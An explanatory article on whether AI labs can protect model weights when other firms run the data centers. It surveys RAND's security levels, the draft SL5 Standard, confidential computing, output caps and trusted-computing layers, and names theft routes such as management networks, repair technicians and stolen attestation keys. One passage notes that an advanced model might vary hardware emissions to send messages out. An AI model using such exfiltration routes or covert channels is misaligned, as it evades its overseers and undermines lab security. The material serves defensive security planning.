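# Can Frontier AI Labs Protect Model Weights on Infrastructure Run by Others?

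## What are model weights, and whose machines do they sit on?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they determine most of what the model can do. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier labs, keep the weights of their best models secret because anyone with a copy can run the model. Several of these labs own few computers and rent them from cloud companies, whose machines may be in a building owned by another firm. The weights have to be on those machines for the model to run. Security engineers disagree about whether a lab in this position can keep its weights from the intelligence services of a major power.

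### Why a copy is enough

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of weights. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. In training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the training text, shifts every weight slightly to improve the guess, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. The trained weights are saved as a set of files. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive sold for home computers.

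Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), a nonprofit American research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and the algorithmic know-how. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers connect. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. These dollar figures are for older models, but the gap between training and running costs remains. The thief also escapes the lab's monitoring and usage rules, and the lab cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports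 about Meta and the French company Mistral.

A lab can keep weights it isn't using in locked storage, but to use them it must load them into the memory of the chips that do the calculations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a nonprofit task force on protecting AI systems from states, lists four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the model to answer requests), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings). A frontier model is too large for one chip, so software spreads it over many. Each group of chips that serves the model needs the full set of weights, so a lab with customers on several continents ends up with many copies.

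Serving customers accounts for the smaller part of computing at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, with less than a third estimated to go on serving customers. The clusters that labs use for training and research therefore need as much protection as the ones behind the public product. Some weights have also sat on researchers' own laptops, according to Thiergart's talk *Security*, though she expects labs to pull them back into data centers. That would remove the risk from laptops but make the weights' security depend more on whoever runs the data centers.

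### How strong an attacker

Most discussion of the problem uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, for systems that can withstand that class. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions in full.

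| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Who can mount it | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates; also a lab's own insiders, with less money and more access | SL3 |
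| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5 |

OC4 and OC5 attackers use human intelligence and physical operations as well as hacking, and can draw on state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications. The two classes differ in how much priority a state gives the operation. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a lab with valuable weights should expect to face one. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation, plus access that the state has built up over decades, and even the strongest states run only a handful.

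RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading institutions, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of those institutions' top-priority operations. The experts RAND consulted also agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about what weaker classes can do. For each level, RAND listed the measures it estimated to be the minimum, but it said the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

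Renting is an advantage at the lowest of RAND's security levels. RAND counts cloud providers' data centers as a security measure in its SL1 benchmark, and says that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms. A small firm would struggle to match the guards and patching routines of Amazon or Google. But the requirements at SL4 and SL5 also cover the building and the hardware, which a tenant does not control.

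### Who holds the building, the machines and the controls

A hosted model can involve up to four parties. The lab trains it and owns the weights. A cloud provider supplies the computing, a building owner supplies the site, power and cooling, and a chip maker designs the processors and writes much of their low-level software. One company may fill several of these roles, and not always the ones an outsider would expect. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, described a September 2026 contract in which Anthropic buys computing from Lambda, a cloud provider. Hut 8, a bitcoin mining company that has moved into data centers, is building the site in Texas and will operate it. Nvidia makes the chips, owns a stake in Lambda, and holds the lease on the facility.

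The ways labs host their weights differ mainly in who controls the building, the machines and the control plane. Whoever controls the building decides who enters, and whoever controls the machines can open, swap or rewire them. The control plane is the set of administrative systems used to create, change and shut down machines and to hand out permissions and keys. A person with enough authority there can work from another country to attach a disk to a different machine or give a new account access to the disk.

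In a **shared cloud** the provider has all three. It runs the building (which it may itself lease), owns the servers and operates the control plane. The lab is one customer among thousands, with an account and permissions that the provider's own systems enforce. Claude reaches many of its users this way. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, concluded in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the weights sit in many of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's ordinary data centers. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety commitments. Habryka inferred this from the long list of regions in which those companies offer Claude, though it is hard to see how else they could serve the model at that scale.

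A lab can rent **dedicated machines in a cloud**, servers that the provider reserves for it alone. This prevents another customer's program on the same server from spying on the lab's program through the hardware they share. The lab may also get more control over the machine's software, down to the operating system. The provider still owns the server and the data hall that houses it, and still runs the control plane, which assigns servers to customers.

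The next step is a **single-tenant site run by a provider**, where a whole campus serves one lab. The largest example is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) reported that Amazon's cloud division had put up seven buildings there in less than a year and filled them with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, all for training and running Claude. By October 2026, the site had grown to the equivalent of about 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips and drew about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a directory entry by the AI research institute Epoch AI. Amazon built the campus, designed and owns the chips, and runs the cloud, so three of the four parties are one company. No other customers share the site, but Amazon's staff still work there.

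In **colocation**, a landlord provides the building, power, cooling and usually the guards, while the lab brings its own servers and runs its own control plane. Globaia, using data from Epoch AI, lists a site in Atlanta that probably fits this description. It has about 12,400 Nvidia chips that belong to SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, and its address carries the name of QTS, a data center landlord. Anthropic seems to be moving some way in this direction. In June 2026, San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed news that the company had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centers and planned to operate them itself. Two months later, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reported that the Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would own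 and fund new sites that Anthropic rents. A lab that leases a building can also rent the chips inside it, in which case a second outside company has a claim on the machines.

The last arrangement is **a site that the lab owns and runs**, where its own employees control the doors, the servers and the control plane. The largest known AI data center in Epoch AI's listing, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI and draws 1,246 megawatts. Meta also trains models at a site it owns, the 676-megawatt Prometheus. Google DeepMind is in much the same position inside Google, which also rents computing capacity to a competing lab.

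OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rely on the first three arrangements. Both own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

### What encryption can and cannot hide

A tenant's main defense against its host is to keep the weights unreadable. Encryption at rest scrambles them on disk, so a thief who steals the drive can't read them without the key. Encryption in transit protects them as they travel over a network. Encryption in use is much harder, because a chip has to multiply unencrypted numbers. The usual approach, called confidential computing, is to decrypt the weights only inside a sealed area of the processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

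The lab then needs to verify that the sealed area is genuine before it sends the key. It does this through attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement of the code and firmware it is running, and the lab releases the key only if the statement matches what it expects. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, so the lab relies on the chip maker under every hosting arrangement, including at a site the lab owns.

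### The dispute

Habryka claims that a lab's weight security is "at most as good as" that of its compute providers. He argues that Anthropic is unlikely to have cameras in the data centers where Claude runs, or entry logs that the provider could not alter. An executive at the provider could therefore send a team to a machine that holds the weights, and a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract them without too much difficulty. Habryka thought this unlikely to happen, and put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year at roughly 6 percent. But a state could gain much of the same access without a dishonest executive, by recruiting the right employee or breaking into the provider's systems.

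Two Anthropic employees answered him in the comments. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applies the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else and that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky guessed that people who can log in to the same machines but lack authorized access to the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out. Outsiders cannot check either statement.

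The better argument for hosting is an engineering one. Thiergart and colleagues call for chips that protect the weights even when an attacker has taken over the host system, tapped the cables between processors, or physically attacked the hardware. A corrupt provider running such chips could still cut off the lab's service, but it could steal only encrypted data. In the same draft, they concede that chips now on sale fall short of this and that the chipmakers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

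Habryka's ceiling holds only if whoever controls the host can read the weights. Those who think hosting can be safe expect encryption in use and attestation to prevent this, so that the provider's honesty hardly matters. Skeptics doubt that either will stop people who own the building and can spend as long as they like alone with the server.

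## What do the two highest security levels require of a data center?

Confidential computing is one of the measures that security engineers have listed for SL4 and SL5. Most of the others concern the network, the building and the people who enter it. A tenant can implement some of them alone, but many depend on the operator and a few on the chip maker.

### RAND's benchmarks

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a lab aiming for SL4 first needs to meet the requirements for SL1 to SL3. By SL3, these already affect the choice of host. RAND expects regular searches of the premises for intruders and hidden devices, and it expects suppliers, including cloud providers, to match the lab's own security.

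At SL4, RAND calls for specialized hardware, rather than software or general-purpose hardware, wherever a failure would expose the weights. This includes a device that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. Guards log every entry and keep phones and other devices away from the machines. The storage has to withstand eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, in which a spy reconstructs data from the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. RAND also lists confidential computing, source-code audits of hardware and occasional tests of employees' integrity. It warns that operators may have to set up data centers differently to meet these requirements.

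The lists also call for independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the rest. They require two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because leading states hold many zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to a product's maker. Layers are harder to keep independent on rented machines. If one provider's administrators control the permissions, the network and the door badges, an attacker who recruits the right administrator might get past all three. RAND's SL4 list also includes "preventing third-party access", and on a rented site the operator is a third party.

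At SL5, the network that stores the weights has no link to the outside world, nobody enters without supervision, and the hardware disables most communication. Engineers prove mathematically that key hardware components do what their designs specify. Hardware and software should come only from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source. The protection should equal what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence.

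RAND exempted weights in production use from full isolation, since a model that answers customers needs some connection. For these weights, it proposed a device modeled on the hardware security module, a sealed box that stores a cryptographic key and uses it on request without releasing it. RAND said in 2024 that such devices still needed research, that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

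The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these lists. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a lab must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. So the lists are more useful for finding gaps in a lab's security than for proving that a site is safe.

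### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard in March 2026. It turns RAND's top level into specific requirements, but covers only those that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design. They wrote it as an overlay, a set of additions and stricter settings, on SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, with a lab able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. On the default path, SL5 will probably come too late for the first labs that automate AI research, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the project.

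Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab whose best model is worth more as a researcher inside the company than as a product. Their network therefore has an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, so a lab could not run a public chatbot from it. The cloud regions that labs now use to serve customers would have to stop serving them to qualify.

Within the network, systems with direct access to the weights sit in weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. A lab may have several enclaves, but it may not connect them directly by network, and it must send large transfers between them on encrypted drives, so installing a new model at five sites would take five deliveries. These rules could also prevent a lab from training one model across distant sites, as some companies now aim to do. *AI Data Center Security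 Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), notes that Microsoft links data centers in different places by dedicated fiber for this purpose.

The building requirements come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for rooms where agencies handle classified intelligence. Every machine on the network, and every office from which staff use it, must be inside such a room, which Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through a mantrap, a pair of interlocking doors that lets guards or sensors catch anyone following an authorized person inside. Shielding blocks radio signals, and special power equipment prevents spies from learning about the computation by measuring the electricity supply.

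Racks that hold the most sensitive models also need their own shielding. It must weaken radio signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. The shielding is partly a defense against foreign spies, but Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages out.

The staffing rules sort employees into five sensitivity levels. People at the top level, who include the custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and employees one level down, needs a top-level escort for the whole visit, and the lab logs what they do. Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a top-level custodian.

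### Who can meet each requirement

Thiergart and colleagues address most of these duties to "the organization" and do not say who must own or run the site. The task force includes security staff from data center landlords, so it presumably knew that labs rent. The table assigns each duty to whoever controls the relevant part of a rented site. In the middle column, "SL4" and "SL5" refer to RAND's benchmarks and "Standard" refers to the SL5 Standard.

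| Requirement | Where it appears | Who can meet it on a rented site |
|---|---|---|
| Vet and monitor the lab's own staff | SL4, Standard | Tenant alone |
| Require two people to approve operations on the weights | Standard | Tenant alone, for its own staff |
| Run only tested and signed code beside the weights | Standard | Tenant writes the rules; chip maker must build in the check |
| Keep each enclave in one facility | Standard | Tenant chooses the site; operator must not move or copy the data |
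| Cut the network off from the outside | SL5, Standard | Operator in a cloud; mostly the tenant in colocation |
| Cap the rate of outgoing data in hardware | SL4, Standard | Operator in a cloud; mostly the tenant in colocation |
| Put two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites | Standard | Operator in a cloud; tenant in colocation |
| Guard the site, log entries, ban devices | SL4 | Operator |
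| Build to the rules for classified rooms | Standard | Operator or landlord |
| Install shielded racks | Standard | Operator in a cloud; tenant in colocation |
| Escort visitors and keep two people present | Standard | Tenant and operator together |
| Protect weights in use with confidential computing | SL4 | Chip maker, and usually the operator |
| Use accelerators (AI chips) that lock out the host computer and resist tampering | Standard | Chip maker, before it finalizes the design |
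| Prove the design of key hardware components | SL5 | Chip maker and other hardware suppliers |

A tenant acting alone can control little beyond its own people and code. With colocation, it also controls the network equipment and racks, but the landlord still controls the walls, power and cooling. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how far Red Zones must be isolated from one another in power, cooling and fire suppression.

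The escort requirement may be the hardest to meet at a site run by a provider. Guo and Tomlinson describe AI data centers where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians are always going in and out. At a campus like New Carlisle, those technicians work for the provider. The lab could escort them around the clock, which would take a large staff with the highest clearance. It could clear the technicians itself, if the provider agreed to let a customer investigate its employees. Or it could take over the repairs, leaving the provider to do little more than lease out the site.

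### The cap on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues treat the cap as the last barrier, which should hold even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the theft. They don't give a number for the cap, which should be set according to the size of the model and the threat.

A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. Sending it out of the data center would take about 185 days at 1 megabit per second, but about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of an ordinary office connection. The same cap on bandwidth also limits how much text the model can send to legitimate users. The last column below assumes four bytes of uncompressed text per token and users who each receive 30 tokens a second.

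| Cap | Time for 2 TB to leave | Users it can serve at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | About 1,000 |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | About 10,000 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | About 100,000 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | About 1 million |

These figures may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits, which some called highly useful and cheap and others called ineffective and harmful. A cap that delays a thief for six months is workable for a lab whose model serves a thousand researchers, but not for a company with a million people online, although compressing the text would help somewhat. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing data-heavy work inside the enclave and sending out only the results, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

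The times in the table are for a thief who takes the whole file through one enclave and uses the entire connection. A thief who hides in normal traffic by using a tenth of a 1 Mbit/s connection would need about five years. Rounding the weights to half their size would halve the time but make the copy slightly worse. Because each enclave holds the same weights, a thief inside ten of them could take a different tenth from each and finish in 18.5 days. A lab with many sites therefore needs a lower cap at each one.

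The cap also applies only to data that passes through the limiter. In a shared cloud, the boundary of the lab's network is the provider's equipment, which the provider's administrators configure. A device with a fixed physical limit is harder to tamper with remotely, but an on-site technician could run a cable around it or copy the weights to a drive and carry them out.

Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart, repair and reconfigure the machine remotely, even when its main operating system is off. These controllers use their own network, called a management network. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists management networks among the routes by which weights could leave. A limiter on the main connection does not cover this route.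 On a provider-run site, the provider needs the management network to keep the machines working, so the lab would have to persuade the provider to put that network behind the limiter as well.

An operator-run limiter can still stop the lab's own employees, or an outside hacker who has broken into the lab's systems but not the operator's, from sending the weights out over the network. It does little against the operator's own staff, or against a state that has recruited one of them. In colocation, the lab can install the limiter inside its own locked area and run the management network itself. The landlord's employees would then have to break into that area, which cameras and alarms under the lab's control could detect.

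### Who vets the staff and who certifies the site

The escort rule depends on how well employees are vetted. Thiergart and colleagues propose that each employee complete a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and that the lab check the answers against sources a company may lawfully use. Candidates for the top two levels and their references would also be interviewed. The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

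Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, and they ask whether it is enough. Their draft leaves open whether labs will need government help, such as classified contracts or new legal powers. They also note that privacy laws in California and Illinois could limit how closely a lab may monitor its employees. A lab that rents its data center would also find it difficult to vet people who work for someone else.

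Thiergart and colleagues are equally unsure whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Government agencies must have their classified rooms accredited, but under the draft the lab's chief security officer or a site security manager does this job. If the operator's manager certifies a rented site, the lab is relying on a company that it is trying not to have to trust. If the lab's own officer certifies it, the lab needs the right to inspect the building, the guards' records and the management network. Neither arrangement gives outsiders much reason to believe the result.

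In a separate report on compliance, RAND described four alternatives. Regulators could enforce a standard on developers of high-risk models, the government could authorize developers for federal use, an industry consortium could certify firms, or companies could regulate themselves and cooperate more closely with government. A certificate from an independent body would be especially useful to tenants, because a lab could make it a condition of the lease instead of negotiating its own inspection rights with every host.

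### What existing standards leave out

No established security standard was written for AI data centers, which makes it hard for a lab to specify in a contract what its host must do. Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's guidance on scientific supercomputers and look for the threats it misses. Besides the management controllers, these include attacks on firmware (the low-level software that starts a machine and survives a reinstallation of its operating system), leaks between customers who share chips, and attacks on the long connections between sites that train a model together.

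The draft also describes a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator wants to protect its facility from malicious code that either of them might run. Guo and Tomlinson point to confidential computing as one answer, and note that high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways. The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, and the personnel to a related effort. Those are the areas where a tenant depends most on its operator. The draft is an analysis meant to prepare for later guidelines, and NIST accepted comments on it until September 25, 2026.

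*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. The standards included SP 800-53, the international standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2, a common type of audit for service companies. The report found many of their controls still useful but identified six gaps.

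Several of the gaps stem from how training clusters work. Conventional security inspects traffic as it enters and leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster flows between chips, at speeds that ordinary inspection tools can't match. Training also produces checkpoints, which are portable copies of the unfinished model's weights that engineers save so they can resume after a failure. Existing standards do too little to protect them. The other gaps concern the management network, where one break-in can spread across the whole cluster; the small number of hardware suppliers, which leaves buyers with little leverage; the difficulty of detecting and containing an attack without stopping expensive work; and physical attacks, including the interception of radio emissions. The Foundation recommends adapting SP 800-53 through an overlay, as Thiergart and colleagues did.

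Its analysis assumes a site with one tenant and one owner, so it doesn't address how a lab and a separate operator should divide the work. The IAPS report, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, comes closer by giving priority to weaknesses for which several vendors and providers share responsibility. It also identifies three neglected kinds of attack: reading secrets from a chip's emissions or power use, tampering with components before installation, and moving the weights out of the building. Its main proposal is a standard that would begin with current best practice and rise in stages to protection against attacks by states. Governments could require the standard in contracts and export rules, and companies could use it to prove their security to customers and insurers.

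Work on new standards has begun. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop lists talks on a framework for an AI data center security standard, a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 overlay, and AI705, which adapts the rules for classified rooms to AI data centers.

Retrofitting an ordinary data center may not bring it up to the top levels, whichever standard prevails. In their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside", and described a special-purpose site with fixed software, no networking and few people present. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that developers could build such sites now from proven technology, at least for running finished models. But their limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for most work, and RAND recommends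 them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

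## What must a lab still trust when another company runs the machines?

Few labs could move all their work to a special-purpose site, so a lab that rents machines has to decide how much of its host's ordinary system to depend on. "Trusted computing base" is security engineers' term for everything the lab depends on.

### From operating systems to data centers

*Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a report for the US Defense Department, defined a trusted computing base as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. That covers the software on one machine, but a rented cluster also depends on chips, cables and technicians. For model weights, the trusted computing base therefore includes all the hardware, software and people whose failure or betrayal would be enough to expose the weights. A component counts as trusted because the weights' secrecy depends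 on it, even if nobody has ever checked it.

Engineers can shrink the trusted computing base, the set of components that must be trusted, or open it to inspection. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief on a service that handles phone users' AI requests in Google's data centers, describes an effort to reduce that set to essential components. Apple began running some of its own AI service on Google's machines in 2026. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, it counts every component as trusted, from the firmware to the application, and promises to publish all the software so that outsiders can examine it.

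Inspecting source code can miss a backdoor, as Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, so that it added a password only he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed, so he made a second change that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login program now looked clean, but every newly compiled copy of the login program still accepted his password.

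Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect users from code built by someone they can't trust. He added that the same trick works at lower levels, where it is harder to find, and that a well-installed bug in a processor's microcode (its built-in instructions) would be "almost impossible to detect".

For software, the problem has a partial solution. A note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture cites a later doctoral dissertation that proposes rebuilding the suspect compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, recommends something similar for the program that handles decrypted weights. The lab and the host each build it from the same source and check that the results match exactly. A lab can't do this with a processor, because it can't manufacture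 a second copy to compare with the one in the rack.

### A rented cluster, layer by layer

The table covers a cluster that an operator runs for a lab, and lists its layers from the chip outward to the building. "Remove" means the lab can keep its weights secret even if an attacker controls that layer. "Check" means the lab can obtain evidence about the layer. "Accept" means it can do neither.

| Layer | What a compromise would expose | What the tenant can do |
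|---|---|---|
| Chip design and signing keys | Weights in use, through a hidden channel; false attestation for any machine | Accept |
| Firmware | Weights in memory, through code that survives a reinstallation | Check which version runs; accept what that version does |
| Management controllers | Remote control of the server, including its firmware | Remove the operator in colocation; mostly accept in a cloud |
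| Virtualization | The memory of every program on the server | Remove with processors that encrypt memory against the host; otherwise accept, perhaps with some checks |
| Network fabric | Weights moving between chips | Remove where the hardware encrypts every link; otherwise accept |
| Storage | Files of weights | Remove by encrypting them under a key the operator cannot use |
| Scheduler | Jobs sent to a doctored machine, with false credentials for it | Check, if the lab verifies the attestation itself |
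| Identity system and key service | The decryption key, and so the weights | Remove by running its own key service; accept for other permissions |
| Repair staff | Drives, memory modules, cables, debugging ports | Accept, or escort them |
| Building | Time and privacy for an attack on the chips | Accept, unless the lab has its own people there |

**Chip design and signing keys.** A chip maker could build in a circuit that leaks the weights, or an intruder could add one to its designs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list tampering with hardware on its way to the data center. A stolen signing key might do more damage than a compromised chip. The thief could run a fake sealed area on an ordinary computer and present a valid signature, so that the lab sends it the key that decrypts the weights.

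**Firmware.** Attestation gives the lab a fingerprint of the firmware, which it can match against a list of approved versions. The security firm CENSUS tested this on Google's A3 machines, which carry Nvidia chips, and found that the basic guarantees worked as intended. But the firmware that starts a protected virtual machine came with a fingerprint and no source code, so a tenant could confirm that it was the approved version without being able to find out everything it does. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists a dishonest manufacturer, interception during delivery and an insider's update as possible sources of malicious firmware. An insider could also install an old version with known flaws, but Google's Titan security chips can prevent this by revoking that version.

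Google places a Titan chip between a server's management controller and the memory the server starts from, so that an intruder who takes over the controller can't quietly replace the startup code. Google also accepts only encrypted, authenticated management traffic, and on servers that use another company's design, it first passes that traffic through its own processor. These measures protect Google against intruders and dishonest employees, but they don't reduce a tenant's dependence on Google.

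**Virtualization.** The hypervisor is the software that divides one server among several virtual machines. On an unprotected system, it can read the weights in the server's memory (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), and so can anyone who controls the host's operating system. Intel and AMD processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory against the hypervisor, which removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base, the set of components a tenant must trust. Amazon's Nitro system keeps a small hypervisor in that set. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) described 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that a new Nitro component keeps virtual machines apart. Saidi, another Amazon vice president, said the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. This would be stronger evidence than an ordinary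 audit, but a tenant would still need to know that Amazon's servers run a program built from the code in the proof, which is the problem Thompson described.

**Network fabric.** Someone who taps a cable or takes control of a router can copy any unencrypted data that crosses it. Google Cloud's engineers design as if every connector, circuit board and cable were hostile, and rely only on what happens inside the chip package. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 design doesn't cover the links between accelerators, though a frontier model can't run without them. Nvidia's newer chips encrypt the short-range links that join a group of chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Traffic between groups travels over a separate network and needs its own encryption.

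Storage is the easiest layer to remove from the set a lab must trust. An operator that holds only encrypted files gains nothing by copying them unless it later obtains the key or someone breaks the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may keep encrypted weights in case that happens. Delay helps the lab, since models tend to lose much of their value within a few years. A forgotten unencrypted backup is probably a bigger danger than stolen encrypted files.

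The scheduler decides which machine runs which job, and in some systems it also verifies the machines. Google's central scheduler, Borg Prime, does both in Private AI Compute. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, describes how Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and issues the server a token, which other servers accept without checking the attestation again. A malicious Borg Prime could therefore give a token to a server modified to send a copy of users' data elsewhere. A tenant that verifies the chip's report itself does not need to trust the scheduler, though a malicious one could still stop its jobs.

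**Identity system and key service.** Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a lab that keeps its encrypted weights and its keys with Amazon. An attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account can find the files and the matching key, edit the policy that controls who may use the key, and decrypt the weights. The company that runs the key service could bypass the policy. *Sovereign 2.0* (Stark and Wilkie, 2026), which is about governments that use foreign clouds, adds logging and remote support to the functions that an outside provider may control. Logs matter to labs too, because a lab that suspects its provider of theft might have to investigate using logs that the provider keeps.

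A lab must still trust the provider's repair staff. According to Google Cloud, a dishonest technician could steal a drive, freeze a memory module so that it keeps its contents while he carries it out, plug a malicious device into a server, attach a debugging tool to the motherboard, or tap a cable. Google can't keep technicians away, because they have a legitimate reason to be there. Encryption makes a stolen drive or memory module useless, but attacks on the processor itself are harder to stop.

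**Building.** An attacker who controls the building has more time than a technician acting alone, who has to finish before a colleague becomes suspicious. A landlord or operator that wanted the weights could close a room for a week, switch off the cameras and blame a cooling fault.

### The argument that some trust is irreducible

Hardware makers will probably improve several of these layers. There is a general argument that they can't remove all of the trust:

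1. A chip can only compute with decrypted weights.
2. While the model runs, decrypted weights therefore exist inside some chip.
3. Whoever possesses a chip can attack it.
4. A lab that is not in the room cannot tell whether someone is doing so.

If these are all true, the lab has to trust whoever possesses the chips. Anderson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the companies that design and build chips, which always have the power to add a hidden channel, "whether they want it or not". Wilson, who works for Amazon, told an industry audience that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

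Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. If it were fast enough, a lab could rent machines from anyone without exposing its weights. Anderson and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the best known methods were many orders of magnitude too slow for AI, and expected this to remain so for the foreseeable future. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also considered the technique too immature. Even if the slowdown were only a thousandfold, the New Carlisle campus, which has the equivalent of about 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would do the work of about 818.

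Another method splits a computation among several independent providers, each of which sees only scrambled data. The providers could recover the secret only if all of them, or a large share, colluded. Anderson and colleagues call this method infeasible too. Researchers have used both methods for small jobs such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation, so for now the weights have to be decrypted.

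A thief who extracts the memory of one chip gets only a slice of a frontier model. To get the rest, he would have to repeat the attack on every chip in the group, probably without stopping the service. But he may not need to attack the chips that hold the weights. If he can extract a chip's attestation key, he can pose as a genuine machine and ask the lab for the whole model. A lab can reduce this risk by sending the keys to the weights only to machines on an approved list, and by limiting how many copies it releases.

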